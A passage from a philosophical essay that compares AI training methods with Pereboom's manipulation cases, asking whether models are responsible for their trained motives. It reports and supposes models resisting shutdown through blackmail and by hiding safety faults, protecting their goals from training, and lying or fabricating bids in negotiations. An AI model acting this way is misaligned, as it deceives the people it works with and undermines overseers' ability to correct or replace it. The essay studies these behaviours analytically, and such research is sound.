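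The variety of training may help to explain when reward-seeking spreads. An agent trained on one game can do well with habits that suit that game. An agent trained on hundreds of different tasks needs many such habits, but working out what the grader rewards is useful in all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate once training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. If real training works the same way, developers who add tasks to make an AI system more useful could strengthen a motive they don't want it to have.

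In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several AI organisations introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked the framework against real reinforcement learning runs. They want to identify the pressures that spread unwanted traits so that developers can address those pressures directly.

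### Can a model shed what training gave it?

Later training can redirect a model's motives. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Each version then sided with the group it was trained to please. Samyani and Jozdien raised a smaller model's scores on tests of beneficial traits with only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, though two other models improved much less.

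This plasticity doesn't make the motives sheddable in Mele's sense, because the engineers made the changes. The dean could hire the brainwashers again to restore Beth's old values, but that wouldn't give Beth the power to shed her new ones. To shed a motive, a model would have to bring about the change voluntarily, for example by choosing its behaviour during training so that the updates weakened the motive.

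Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. A person who refuses a first cigarette for fear of forming a habit reasons similarly. However, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it already had, and considering how one's actions affect one's character doesn't show that one could change it. The observation counts more against Courtenage's comparison with covert manipulation, which assumes that a machine is unaware of its design. A model can at least suspect that training is shaping it, while Plum in Case 2 apparently has no such suspicion about his programming.

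### How much of Case 2 remains

Developers could build Model 2 without writing concern for its own survival into its code. They could reward answers that put the model's survival first, test the result and continue until the trait was strong enough. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b show that developers can deliberately instil a motive this way. Pereboom never says how his neuroscientists program Plum, and it would be odd if Plum's responsibility depended on whether they wrote his selfishness into his brain or produced it by rewarding selfish thoughts. Fischer, who holds Plum responsible in Case 2, could also hold Model 2 responsible whichever method its developers used.

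The resemblance is weaker when nobody wanted the trait. Suppose training reinforced Model 2's concern for its own survival because that concern happened to accompany good answers, and its developers never noticed. Then no one intended the model to hide the fault. Courtenage's argument loses much of its force here, since he says that design controls a machine so that its creators can be sure it will achieve their goals, and this machine defeats those goals.

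In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) counts an agent as designed if someone intentionally creates or modifies it to have a function that explains a good deal of what it does. Changing one gene in an embryo to protect the future person from cancer isn't designing a person, because the change explains so little of that person's behaviour. Selective breeding probably did design dogs. All AI systems count as designed, but Gudmunsen argues that design rules out responsibility only when the designers' actions are the causal source of what the agent does, as they usually are. Developers could avoid being the causal source by letting evolutionary forces shape the agent.

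Reinforcement learning is more like dog breeding than natural selection, because developers choose the tasks and what the grader rewards. But a breeder who selects for tameness may also get floppy ears, and training can likewise produce traits that developers didn't aim for. Gudmunsen's test doesn't clearly settle whether developers are the source of such traits, since their actions produced them unintentionally.

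Pereboom thinks we would still excuse Plum if a machine that nobody designed had programmed him, so an accidental motive should excuse Model 2 as much as a deliberate one. On his view, Model 2 still resembles Plum in Case 2 because it acts on a motive whose origin it never controlled. Someone who excuses Plum because other people wanted him to kill White will think the comparison fails when the motive is accidental.

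The timing of training also matters. When pretraining begins, a model's weights are random numbers and there is no agent whose control anyone could bypass, so pretraining resembles the work of Mele's devil. Reinforcement learning usually comes later, when the model already has many dispositions. If some of them amount to values of its own, developers who replace them do to the model what the dean did to Beth.

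## Upbringing and preference-based training

In Case 3, Plum's community trains him as a child to reason selfishly, and the training is complete before he can prevent or alter it. Much of the case's force comes from this timing. If Plum had joined the community at thirty, knowing how it trained people, many of us would partly blame him for what he became.

Model 3 keeps the same safety records as Model 1 and Model 2 and hides the same fault, but nobody planned for it to hide anything. Its developers used preference-based post-training, and the judges tended to prefer answers in which the model defended its own continued operation, perhaps because those answers sounded diligent.

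Post-training differs from an upbringing in its timing. By the time it begins, a language model has absorbed many texts about how companies train language models, so it may understand its training to some extent and still be unable to stop it. That makes it more like an adult in a re-education camp than a young child, who can neither understand his upbringing nor stop it. The model also has less chance to recover afterwards. Plum has years of adult life in which to reconsider what the community taught him, but once developers fix a model's weights, it can reconsider only within a conversation or with the help of whatever notes the surrounding software keeps.

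### How judges' choices change a model

A judge reads a prompt and two possible answers, and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, but the judges can't assess every answer the model will ever write. So the developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward *r*. The rewards of two answers give the probability that a judge would prefer the first:

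P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the rewards are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result, so a reward measures only how an answer compares with others. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices more probable. The usual penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the judge's choice. Here it would be 0.20 if the judge picked the first answer and 1.70 if the second, so less probable choices incur larger penalties.

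The developers then train the language model itself. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to some prompt, and π(y) for the new model's probability. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

The *divergence* D is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new model moves away from the old one. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model is an imperfect copy of the judges.

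The best possible solution has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, and the model starts out giving each half the time. With β = 1, the weights are 0.5 × 7.39 = 3.69 and 0.5 × 1.65 = 0.82, so the better answer's share is 3.69 out of 4.52, or 82%. Giving the better answer 82% of the time yields an average reward of 1.73 and a divergence penalty of 0.22, for a total of 1.51. Always giving it would raise the reward to 2.0 but also raise the penalty to 0.69, for a lower total of 1.31.

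If the better answer instead starts at 1%, the weights are 0.01 × 7.39 = 0.07 and 0.99 × 1.65 = 1.63, so its probability rises only to about 4%. Its odds increase by a factor of about 4.5 in both examples, but they start much lower in this one. Lowering β to 0.25 would raise its probability from 1% to about 80%. An answer that starts with zero probability would stay at zero however much the judges liked it. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula explains why the same judges can have very different effects on models with different starting points.

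### Training without a reward model, and training on written principles

*Direct preference optimisation* skips the reward model. The solution above can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the two probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The probability that a judge prefers the first answer becomes

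σ(β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))

Developers can therefore adjust the language model directly until this expression fits the judges' choices. In the example that began at 50%, the two logarithms are 0.49 and −1.01, which differ by the original 1.5. The language model now contains an implicit reward model. The two kinds of reward model can learn different things from the same choices. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses a simplified setting in which both kinds fit the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit one fails on word-pieces that weren't in the training data.

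Neither method records why a judge preferred an answer. Developers can supply reasons by writing down the principles they want the model to follow. In Anthropic's version, *constitutional AI*, the model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training, as Fortune (2026) describes, so developers rely less on human feedback. An AI judge can also use the principles to choose between two answers, and its choices go into the same calculation as a human judge's.

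The first set of principles for Anthropic's model Claude, published in 2023, gave few reasons. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), it consisted of short rules telling an AI judge to choose the response that best fitted some description. Anthropic took the rules from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, which let the company justify its choice of sources instead of each rule. The constitution that replaced it in January 2026 gives Claude an argument for every value.

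### Who does the training, and what they want

Parents, teachers and neighbours bring up a child. Paid raters and the staff who write their guidelines help shape a language model, but other models now do much of the judging and writing, and sometimes the model being trained does it too. In one of the experiments below, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the answers that researchers then used to train it. Plum's upbringing includes nothing like this, unless we imagine that the community set him exercises and had him correct his own work by its standards.

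The neuroscientists in Case 2 want Plum to end up killing White, whereas the community in Case 3 wants him to have a certain character. AI developers also want their models to have a certain character. Anthropic told Fortune that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways if they are to use good judgment in new situations. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2026 constitution as a 79-page explanation written in the hope that a model able to understand reasons will generalise better than one trained to follow rules.

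OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) gives a similar motive, which is that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn those values, and that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

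OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to have somewhat different characters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI still relies on principles of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI has also said that it doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be ruling on morality at a very broad level.

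These intentions are better than those of Plum's community, but that makes no difference to Pereboom's argument, which covers praise as well as blame. If Plum deserves no blame for the selfishness his community taught him, a model deserves no praise for the honesty its developers taught it. Model 3 reflects less well on the developers, because its judges rewarded a trait that the guidelines may never have mentioned.

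### What the model was like before

The factor π₀(y) in the solution represents what the model was already disposed to say. With a moderate β, preference-based training mostly selects among these dispositions. In this respect it resembles raising a child who already has a temperament, since parents can encourage a bold child's boldness more easily than they can make a shy child bold. Very strong training, or a very low β, is closer to what the brainwashers did to Beth.

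Beth had values of her own, but it is doubtful that a model fresh from pretraining has anything comparable, since it can continue honest and dishonest writing equally readily. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model falls back on what it absorbed in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In a fictional scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Post-training seems to have attached better behaviour to one character without removing the others. If so, it didn't override any settled values, but it also didn't shape the whole model as a community's upbringing shapes a whole child.

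The effects of Plum's upbringing have to last until he meets White. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that later training on harmless, unrelated material could erase a model's trained restraint while leaving its abilities intact. The restraint survived better if the model had first been trained on documents explaining it, or if the original training had included some of the model's own ordinary answers.

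*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats human feedback as a kind of socialisation and derives a result for an idealised learner that keeps all its past experience. If the learner formed a disposition from *n* observations of how to behave, reversing it takes about *n* contrary observations. But the median time until the learner's first violation grows only as √(2*n* log 2), which is about 118 for *n* = 10,000. So an upbringing could be very hard to undo and still fail to guarantee good conduct for long. The paper also proposes an experiment that would give a real language model human feedback either before or after training that rewards only completing tasks. The results would indicate whether early training has the especially strong influence on a model that we tend to think it has on a child.

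### Whether the trainee can object

Anthropic and OpenAI each leave a model some room to disagree, as sensible parents sometimes do with a child who objects to his upbringing. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's document, a model should flag its disagreements but must support human efforts to oversee it, correct it and shut it down. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution makes the company's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*.

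The model still has no veto over its own training, because the training program treats an objection like any other answer. Suppose a model objects to some instruction 10% of the time, and objecting earns a reward 1.5 lower than complying. With β = 1, the optimal solution reduces objections to about 2%. A child with strict parents may also learn to keep quiet, but can still disagree in private. With a model, it is much harder to tell whether training removed the disagreement or only its expression.

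Developers can also ask a finished model what it thinks of the values they gave it. *Claude’s Constitution*, an outside reader's notes on one of Anthropic's published model reports, describes an experiment in which four Claude models read the constitution and were each asked 25 times whether they endorsed it. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its responses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. In one response, a model wrote that the values "feel like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing".

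If a company trains a model to hold certain values and the training works, the model will approve of those values whether or not they are good, so its approval is mainly evidence that the training worked. This wouldn't matter to Frankfurt, who doesn't ask where an endorsement came from. But even by his standard, the evidence that models endorse their trained values is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that after training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A person who described her family's values one way and her own another wouldn't have fully adopted her family's values.

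*Artificial Persons* (2026) considers a more general worry, that an AI system can't be the author of its own values because extensive training must have disposed it towards some of them. The paper uses John Rawls's idea that persons have two moral powers: a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. One reply is that autonomy in Rawls's sense consists in having these powers, so a system that can exercise them needs nothing more to be autonomous in that sense. The paper also argues that requiring independence from all such influence would be too demanding for human beings as well.

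Most compatibilists would welcome that second point, but it achieves little against Pereboom, who agrees that human beings fail the demanding standard and concludes that they don't deserve blame. Rawls, moreover, was interested in who should count as a free and equal citizen, and someone could meet that standard and still not deserve to suffer for a murder.

### What explanations add to training

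If a judge prefers a polite refusal to a rude one, the training data records the preference but not the reason. A model would plausibly learn something different if it also received the reason. Several experiments from 2026 support this, although most of them compare explanations with *demonstrations* (examples of good behaviour to imitate) rather than with rewards.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers after instructing the model to think carefully about its values, and deleted those instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts,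 but in the new set it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. Training on the new set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

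The study came closer to comparing reasons with rewards when the researchers selected demonstrations by the scores of a preference model, the kind of network that supplies the rewards in preference-based training. This worked even less well than only removing the transcripts with bad behaviour. The researchers blame the network, whose scores poorly reflected how an AI should behave in such situations, so the result may be weak evidence about rewards in general. They also report that using the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards had similar effects. Reasons and rewards are compatible, since a grader can reward an answer for the reasons it gives.

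In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of examples. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about its supposed values, and then on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. In the first copy's documents, the reason for these preferences was that good things should be affordable; in the second's, it was a fondness for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the explanations.

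Li and colleagues then tried this with larger models and a more serious matter. They wrote a document explaining, among other things, why the fear of being shut down can impair an agent's judgement. In test scenarios where a model could do harm to avoid being replaced, training on the document and then on ordinary conversations reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much.

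Adding more detailed rules helps too. Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a document with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules, to about the same length as the version with reasons. Both additions improved behaviour in new situations. The reasons worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. In one of the two models tested, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with extra rules.

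De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then checked whether it would also box its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on the examples alone, and 94.5% of the time when each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answers. But the rate was still 62.5% when that sentence was replaced with an irrelevant one, stating only that this was one question from a larger set. The researchers have no explanation for that result. Some of the apparent effect of giving a reason may come from adding any sentence at all, though none of the irrelevant sentences they tried worked as well as the real one.

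The idea that explanations help a system generalise is older than these studies. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that simple agents were much better at picking the odd one out, including in new situations, when their training included explanations.

### Education or manipulation

Pereboom doesn't specify how the training in Case 3 works. Plum's community might give him reasons and encourage him to question them, which we would normally call education, or it might reward selfish remarks with sweets until he makes them automatically, which is conditioning. A compatibilist might hold the educated Plum responsible and excuse the conditioned one, on the ground that conditioning is *bypassing*, meaning that it changes his attitudes without engaging his capacities to assess and control them.

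By this standard, it isn't enough that a model's training data contains reasons. A person who reads a bad argument can see that it is bad and remain unpersuaded, but training a model on that argument makes each of its tokens more probable in context, however weak the argument is. The calculation has no step at which the model accepts or rejects the conclusion. Reasons in the training data could therefore shape a model much as rewards do, except that the model also learns to recite the reasons.

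Some of the findings fit this picture well. In the cheese experiment, each copy took on whichever value its documents described, and a fondness for America is a poor reason to prefer cream cheese. de la Fuente and Conmy also trained a model to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving, which is the trait that leads Model 3 to hide the fault. The trait was strongest when the training answers spelled out the model's own stake in continuing, such as the unfinished work that a shutdown would lose. Explanations can therefore strengthen an unwanted motive as well as a good one. In one test, the model worked on a university help desk during a change of systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university keep it running.

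Kutasov and colleagues' deleted instructions raise a similar concern. One told the model that it was deeply opposed to deception. The model wrote its answers under that instruction, and the trained model then learned to produce such answers without it. This is a little like telling a child an opinion and arranging for him to remember it later as his own idea.

Still, a model needs some understanding to do what the copies in the cheese experiment did. To get from cheese to transport, the first copy had to apply the idea of affordability to things its training conversations never mentioned, using what it already knew about their prices. A conditioned reflex doesn't extend to new cases in this way. Claude also has to reason when it rewrites an answer to fit a principle, because it must work out what the principle requires, but this training doesn't require it to judge whether the principle is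 correct.

Researchers could test which description fits better by taking away the basis of the reason after training. They could tell the copy that values affordability that Brie now costs less than cream cheese. If it switched to Brie, its preference would depend on the reason it had learned, whereas if it stuck with cream cheese, the explanation had only helped to install a habit. A harder test would be to argue against affordability itself, using good arguments in some trials and bad ones in others, and see whether the good ones had more effect. Researchers could also check whether sound explanations take hold more easily than unsound ones during training. A model that passed all these tests would have acquired more than a disposition to accept what its developers told it.

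It would be unfair to expect more of a model than of a child. Children accept their parents' reasons long before they can evaluate them, and the standards they later use to do so come largely from the same upbringing. For education, it probably matters most whether children can use these standards to criticise their teachers. Plum's community teaches him morality along with selfishness, so he has the means to see what is wrong with how it raised him. Model 3 may also have the means to see what is wrong with its training. If that training also taught it to care about people's safety, it had a reason to report the fault and could have recognised and acted on that reason.

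Pereboom would give this difference little weight. He could describe a community that gives Plum reasons at every step, and point out that Plum never controlled which reasons he would find convincing. Fischer and Ravizza would give it much more weight, because they require an agent to base his view of himself on the evidence in an appropriate way. A model that learned to call itself responsible because judges liked that answer would not meet this requirement, even if the answer was true.

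## Ordinary causes and the place of the whole training process

In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and nobody has tried to make him selfish. It is hard to find anything like this in a model's history, because developers build models on purpose and keep adjusting them until satisfied with the result. Some parts of the history are accidental, though. Training starts from random weights, but these contain almost no dispositions. A hardware fault could make a model selfish without any manipulator, but that would be closer to a case that De Marco and Cyr discuss than to an ordinary upbringing. In their case, an electromagnetic storm turns a gentle woman named Natalie into a killer overnight.

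Pretraining is the best candidate for an ordinary cause. Someone who writes a memoir about selling carpets, or complains on a forum about a dishonest landlord, isn't trying to shape a model, but millions of such writers still affect what it becomes, much as neighbours and strangers affect a child without meaning to.

### Dispositions from ordinary text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how this could happen. To predict text well, a model has to learn how a wide range of characters think and behave. They gave the start of a story to a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been through pretraining. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. On their account, post-training then selects and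 refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model can already produce.

Some traits of the finished Assistant are hard to explain by post-training alone. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal that it must not reveal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it.

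In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such writing by training small models from scratch and varying what the training text contained about AI. They asked each model to choose between two actions, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one that secretly kept the model's own goals. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, along with stories about hostile machines, lowered the rate to 31%. Writing about AI includes research papers that warn about deceptive systems, and the people who wrote them presumably hoped to make such behavior less likely.

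Answers to two-option questions are limited evidence about how an agent would act, but they suggest that text can produce a disposition nobody wanted. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in one model's English answers to moral questions with its training data and found that 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's text, so most matches would come from there anyway, and a matching phrase may not have caused the answer.

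Other dispositions seem to come later. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed models through training to see when they acquired their tendency to give way under pressure. During pretraining, a model's reactions to pressure added little to predictions of where the finished model would give way. Those reactions became informative only in post-training. So pretraining is like Case 4 for only some of a model's dispositions, and we have to check which ones.

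### Text that developers choose

Developers choose which text to train a model on. About 80% of the pretraining text for *OPEN-1B* (2026) came from the web, but automated classifiers had already selected much of it for quality or educational value. *K2-V2* (2025) preferred natural text and treated the number of years a document had persisted as a sign of quality. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), other models scored every document on qualities such as factual accuracy, grammar and safety.

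Developers still play a part in the selection when they use software to do it. Buckareff similarly says that a device implanted in someone's brain can carry out its designer's intentions by proxy. But selection also happens in a normal childhood, since parents choose schools and books. The purpose of the selection matters more. Filtering out cruel pages to make a model kinder is closer to the community's training in Case 3 than filtering out ungrammatical pages, which may change the model's character, but only by accident.

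Some of the text isn't ordinary. For the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, most of it rephrased web pages. Rephrasing might leave the original attitudes mostly intact, but developers can also write documents to instil an attitude. Tice and colleagues did this with documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. These made up about 1% of the training text, yet they reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the rate was still 9%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

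So pretraining resembles Case 4 only where developers left the relevant text alone. Even then, a developer who knows about these results and changes nothing can foresee some of the consequences. Parents who let a child watch violent films can also foresee some of the effects, but they haven't programmed the child to be violent.

### Several cases in one history

A model in use has usually been pretrained on a mixture of found and synthetic text, then post-trained in several ways. It also has instructions in its prompt, and its developers may be steering it. It is therefore a mistake to ask which of Plum's cases the model as a whole belongs to. One can ask where a particular disposition came from, but the answer may still involve more than one case.

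One reason is that preference-based training multiplies the odds of each behavior after pretraining. Suppose a model lies 10% of the time after pretraining, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the rewards multiply those odds by 9. The model now lies half the time, and that 50% can't meaningfully be divided between the two stages.

Real training can be less predictable. Tice and colleagues gave one model extra documents about badly behaved AI systems, and it initially made more bad choices than a model trained on ordinary text. After both models went through the same post-training, it made fewer. The prompts used in training also matter. Marks and colleagues describe models that began to express a desire to harm people after training on insecure computer code. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

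The mixture could also change as developers do more post-training. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, leaves open whether post-training gives models goals that don't belong to any character they learned from text. If it does, those goals have a history more like Case 2 or Case 3, however much ordinary text the model was trained on first.

The table compares five kinds of influence. An influence counts as direct if it acts on the states that produce the decision, as the neuroscientists' intervention does in Case 1. It works through reasons if it gives the agent considerations the agent can assess and reject.

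| Influence | Is it direct? | When does it come? | Does anyone intend a specific act? | Did an agent already exist? | Does it work through reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Yes | Just before or during the decision | Sometimes | Yes, unless it begins with the conversation | No |
| Built-in objectives | No, it shapes the weights | At the start or during training | Sometimes, but usually only a kind of result | No, if developers fix the objective at the start | No |
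| Preference training | No, it shapes the weights | After pretraining, before use | Rarely; judges favour kinds of answer | Doubtful | Mostly no, though developers can add explanations |
| Pretraining | No, it shapes the weights | First | No, unless developers add text for that purpose | No | No, though the text contains many reasons |
| Instructions in the prompt | No, the model processes them as input | During use, before the answer | Sometimes | Usually | Usually |

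The column about an existing agent follows De Marco and Cyr's distinction between *mid-life manipulation*, which changes someone who is already an agent, and *original design*, which happens before the agent exists. Preference training is hard to classify because a model that has only been pretrained can produce many characters but may not have settled values of its own.

### Why prompting fits none of the cases

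An instruction in a prompt differs from the manipulation in Pereboom's four cases, where nobody asks Plum to kill White. The instruction can come just before the decision, like the button press in Case 1, and can name the act just as precisely. But the model receives it as text that it can compare with its other information, and it may refuse. An employer's instruction is a better comparison, and we don't usually excuse an employee who lies to a customer just because the boss suggested it.

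Many prompts specify a goal and leave the means open. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Its prompt described it as the owner of a vending machine, told it "to generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. As in Case 2, somebody else supplied the goal, but Plum doesn't know about his programming, whereas Claude could read its goal and consider whether a particular way of making money was acceptable.

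Unlike an order to a human being, a prompt can also help determine which character answers. According to Marks and colleagues, a model that has only been pretrained will act as a rudimentary assistant if its input begins with sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful. Such a prompt can't simply be giving an existing character a reason. If the agent exists only for the length of the conversation, the prompt is there at the beginning of its life, as the programming is in Case 2. Whether a prompt persuades an agent or helps to create one therefore depends on what we take the agent to be. None of the four cases includes an influence with this ambiguity.

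### One lie with four histories

Real histories mix several influences, so a series of cases that isolates each one has to be partly fictional. In the cases so far, Models 1 to 3 hid a safety fault to avoid being replaced. A lie told while bargaining is a better example for all four models, because people often tell such lies and ordinary text is full of them.

AI systems already do something similar. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model fabricated supplier bids while setting a profit record in a simulated vending business. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models made up claims about their alternatives to a deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had five models bargain over goods such as rice and soap. GPT-5.2, one of the five, rated the honesty of them all from 0 (outright lies) to 4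 (complete openness), where 1 meant misleading but technically true. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, buyers averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy cardboard boxes. A supplier asks for $2.00 a box. The agent replies that a competitor has offered $1.70, which it knows is false, and the supplier agrees to $1.80. The agent wants the lower price for selfish reasons, since good results make the company more likely to keep using it. It often bargains hard and approves of doing so. It would have told the truth if it had expected the supplier to check. It can also regulate its conduct by moral reasons, and usually does when it has little to gain by ignoring them. As before, we stipulate that it meets every other requirement for deserving blame that both sides accept. We also suppose that the software always picks the most probable word-piece, so that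 nothing is left to chance.

In Model 1, engineers steer the agent towards selfish reasoning just before it considers its reply. They know that it will then lie, and that it would otherwise have bargained honestly.

In Model 2, the agent's makers gave it a selfish objective at the start, intending it to one day tell a lie like this one. Nobody interferes with it afterwards.

In Model 3, the judges in preference-based training rewarded sharp dealing, such as bluffing and pressuring the other side. They wanted a tough negotiator and had no particular lie in mind.

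In Model 4, the agent's readiness to lie came from ordinary text about people buying, selling and trying to look good at work. Nobody chose the text to make the agent ready to lie, and later training neither rewarded nor discouraged that readiness.

Model 3 has a fairly close real counterpart. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3-8B, to make more money from bargaining. The model became better at negotiating but less honest. Its reward was profit, while Model 3's was a judge's approval of sharp dealing, but in both cases developers encourage a way of bargaining without planning a specific lie.

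A real Model 4 is harder to find. The five models that misled their opponents had all been through post-training, so we can't tell from their behaviour how much of the deception came from ordinary text. To investigate this, researchers could adapt Tice and colleagues' method by removing stories and advice about deceptive bargaining from the pretraining text, keeping the post-training the same, and checking whether the finished model lied less.

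### What the models share with Plum, and what they lack

In all four models, the same kind of agent makes the same decision for the same selfish reasons, and factors beyond its control determine that decision. This matches Plum's cases, as does the shrinking role of other people's intentions. Somebody intends the lie in Models 1 and 2, the developers intend only a style of bargaining in Model 3, and nobody intends even that in Model 4.

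Pereboom also stipulates that the brain events behind Plum's decision are exactly the same in all four cases. The AI series can match this in principle. If engineers add one fixed vector at a given layer throughout a conversation, the result is the same as if that vector were built into the layer as a constant. Training in Models 2 to 4 could therefore, by a very unlikely coincidence, produce networks that perform exactly the same calculation as the steered Model 1.

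However, the human and AI cases have different backgrounds. Pereboom describes his strategy as subtracting the manipulation and arguing that the agent is still not responsible. Without the button press, Plum in Case 1 is an ordinary man, but without the steering, the agent in Model 1 is still one that its developers trained for the job. In Case 2, Plum lives an ordinary life for decades between the programming and the murder, and many of the people who influence him have no connection to the neuroscientists. Model 2 may have no such independent life.

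Model 4's ordinary influences also differ from Plum's. A child's family and neighbours respond to what he does, so he can argue with them and discover that his lies hurt them. In pretraining, Model 4 learned from written accounts of how people treat one another, but the people who wrote them never interacted with it.

Nobody chose Model 4's readiness to lie, but the model still has makers, the people who collected the text, ran the training and put the agent to work as a buyer. Any artificial agent will have makers in this sense, so the AI series can't end with an agent that nobody made. Pereboom's spontaneously generated machine doesn't provide one, because it replaces only the neuroscientists, not Plum. The same is true of the force field that Mele uses for this purpose, according to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. The purchasing agent itself would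 have to come together by accident, and then it would no longer be artificial in the usual sense.

An agent can have a maker who didn't intend its motives. Parents can deliberately have a child and make many decisions about his education without wanting him to become a liar. Model 4's developers are in a similar position, except that they can test the agent for dishonesty before using it and retrain it if they don't like the results.

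Some people think that human beings have a maker too. As an example of intentional causation confined to the beginning, Pereboom mentions Leibniz's theological determinism, on which God's creation of the world settles everything that happens in it. On that view, Plum in Case 4 has a maker who knew about the murder in advance.

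## Whether anything relevant changes from one case to the next

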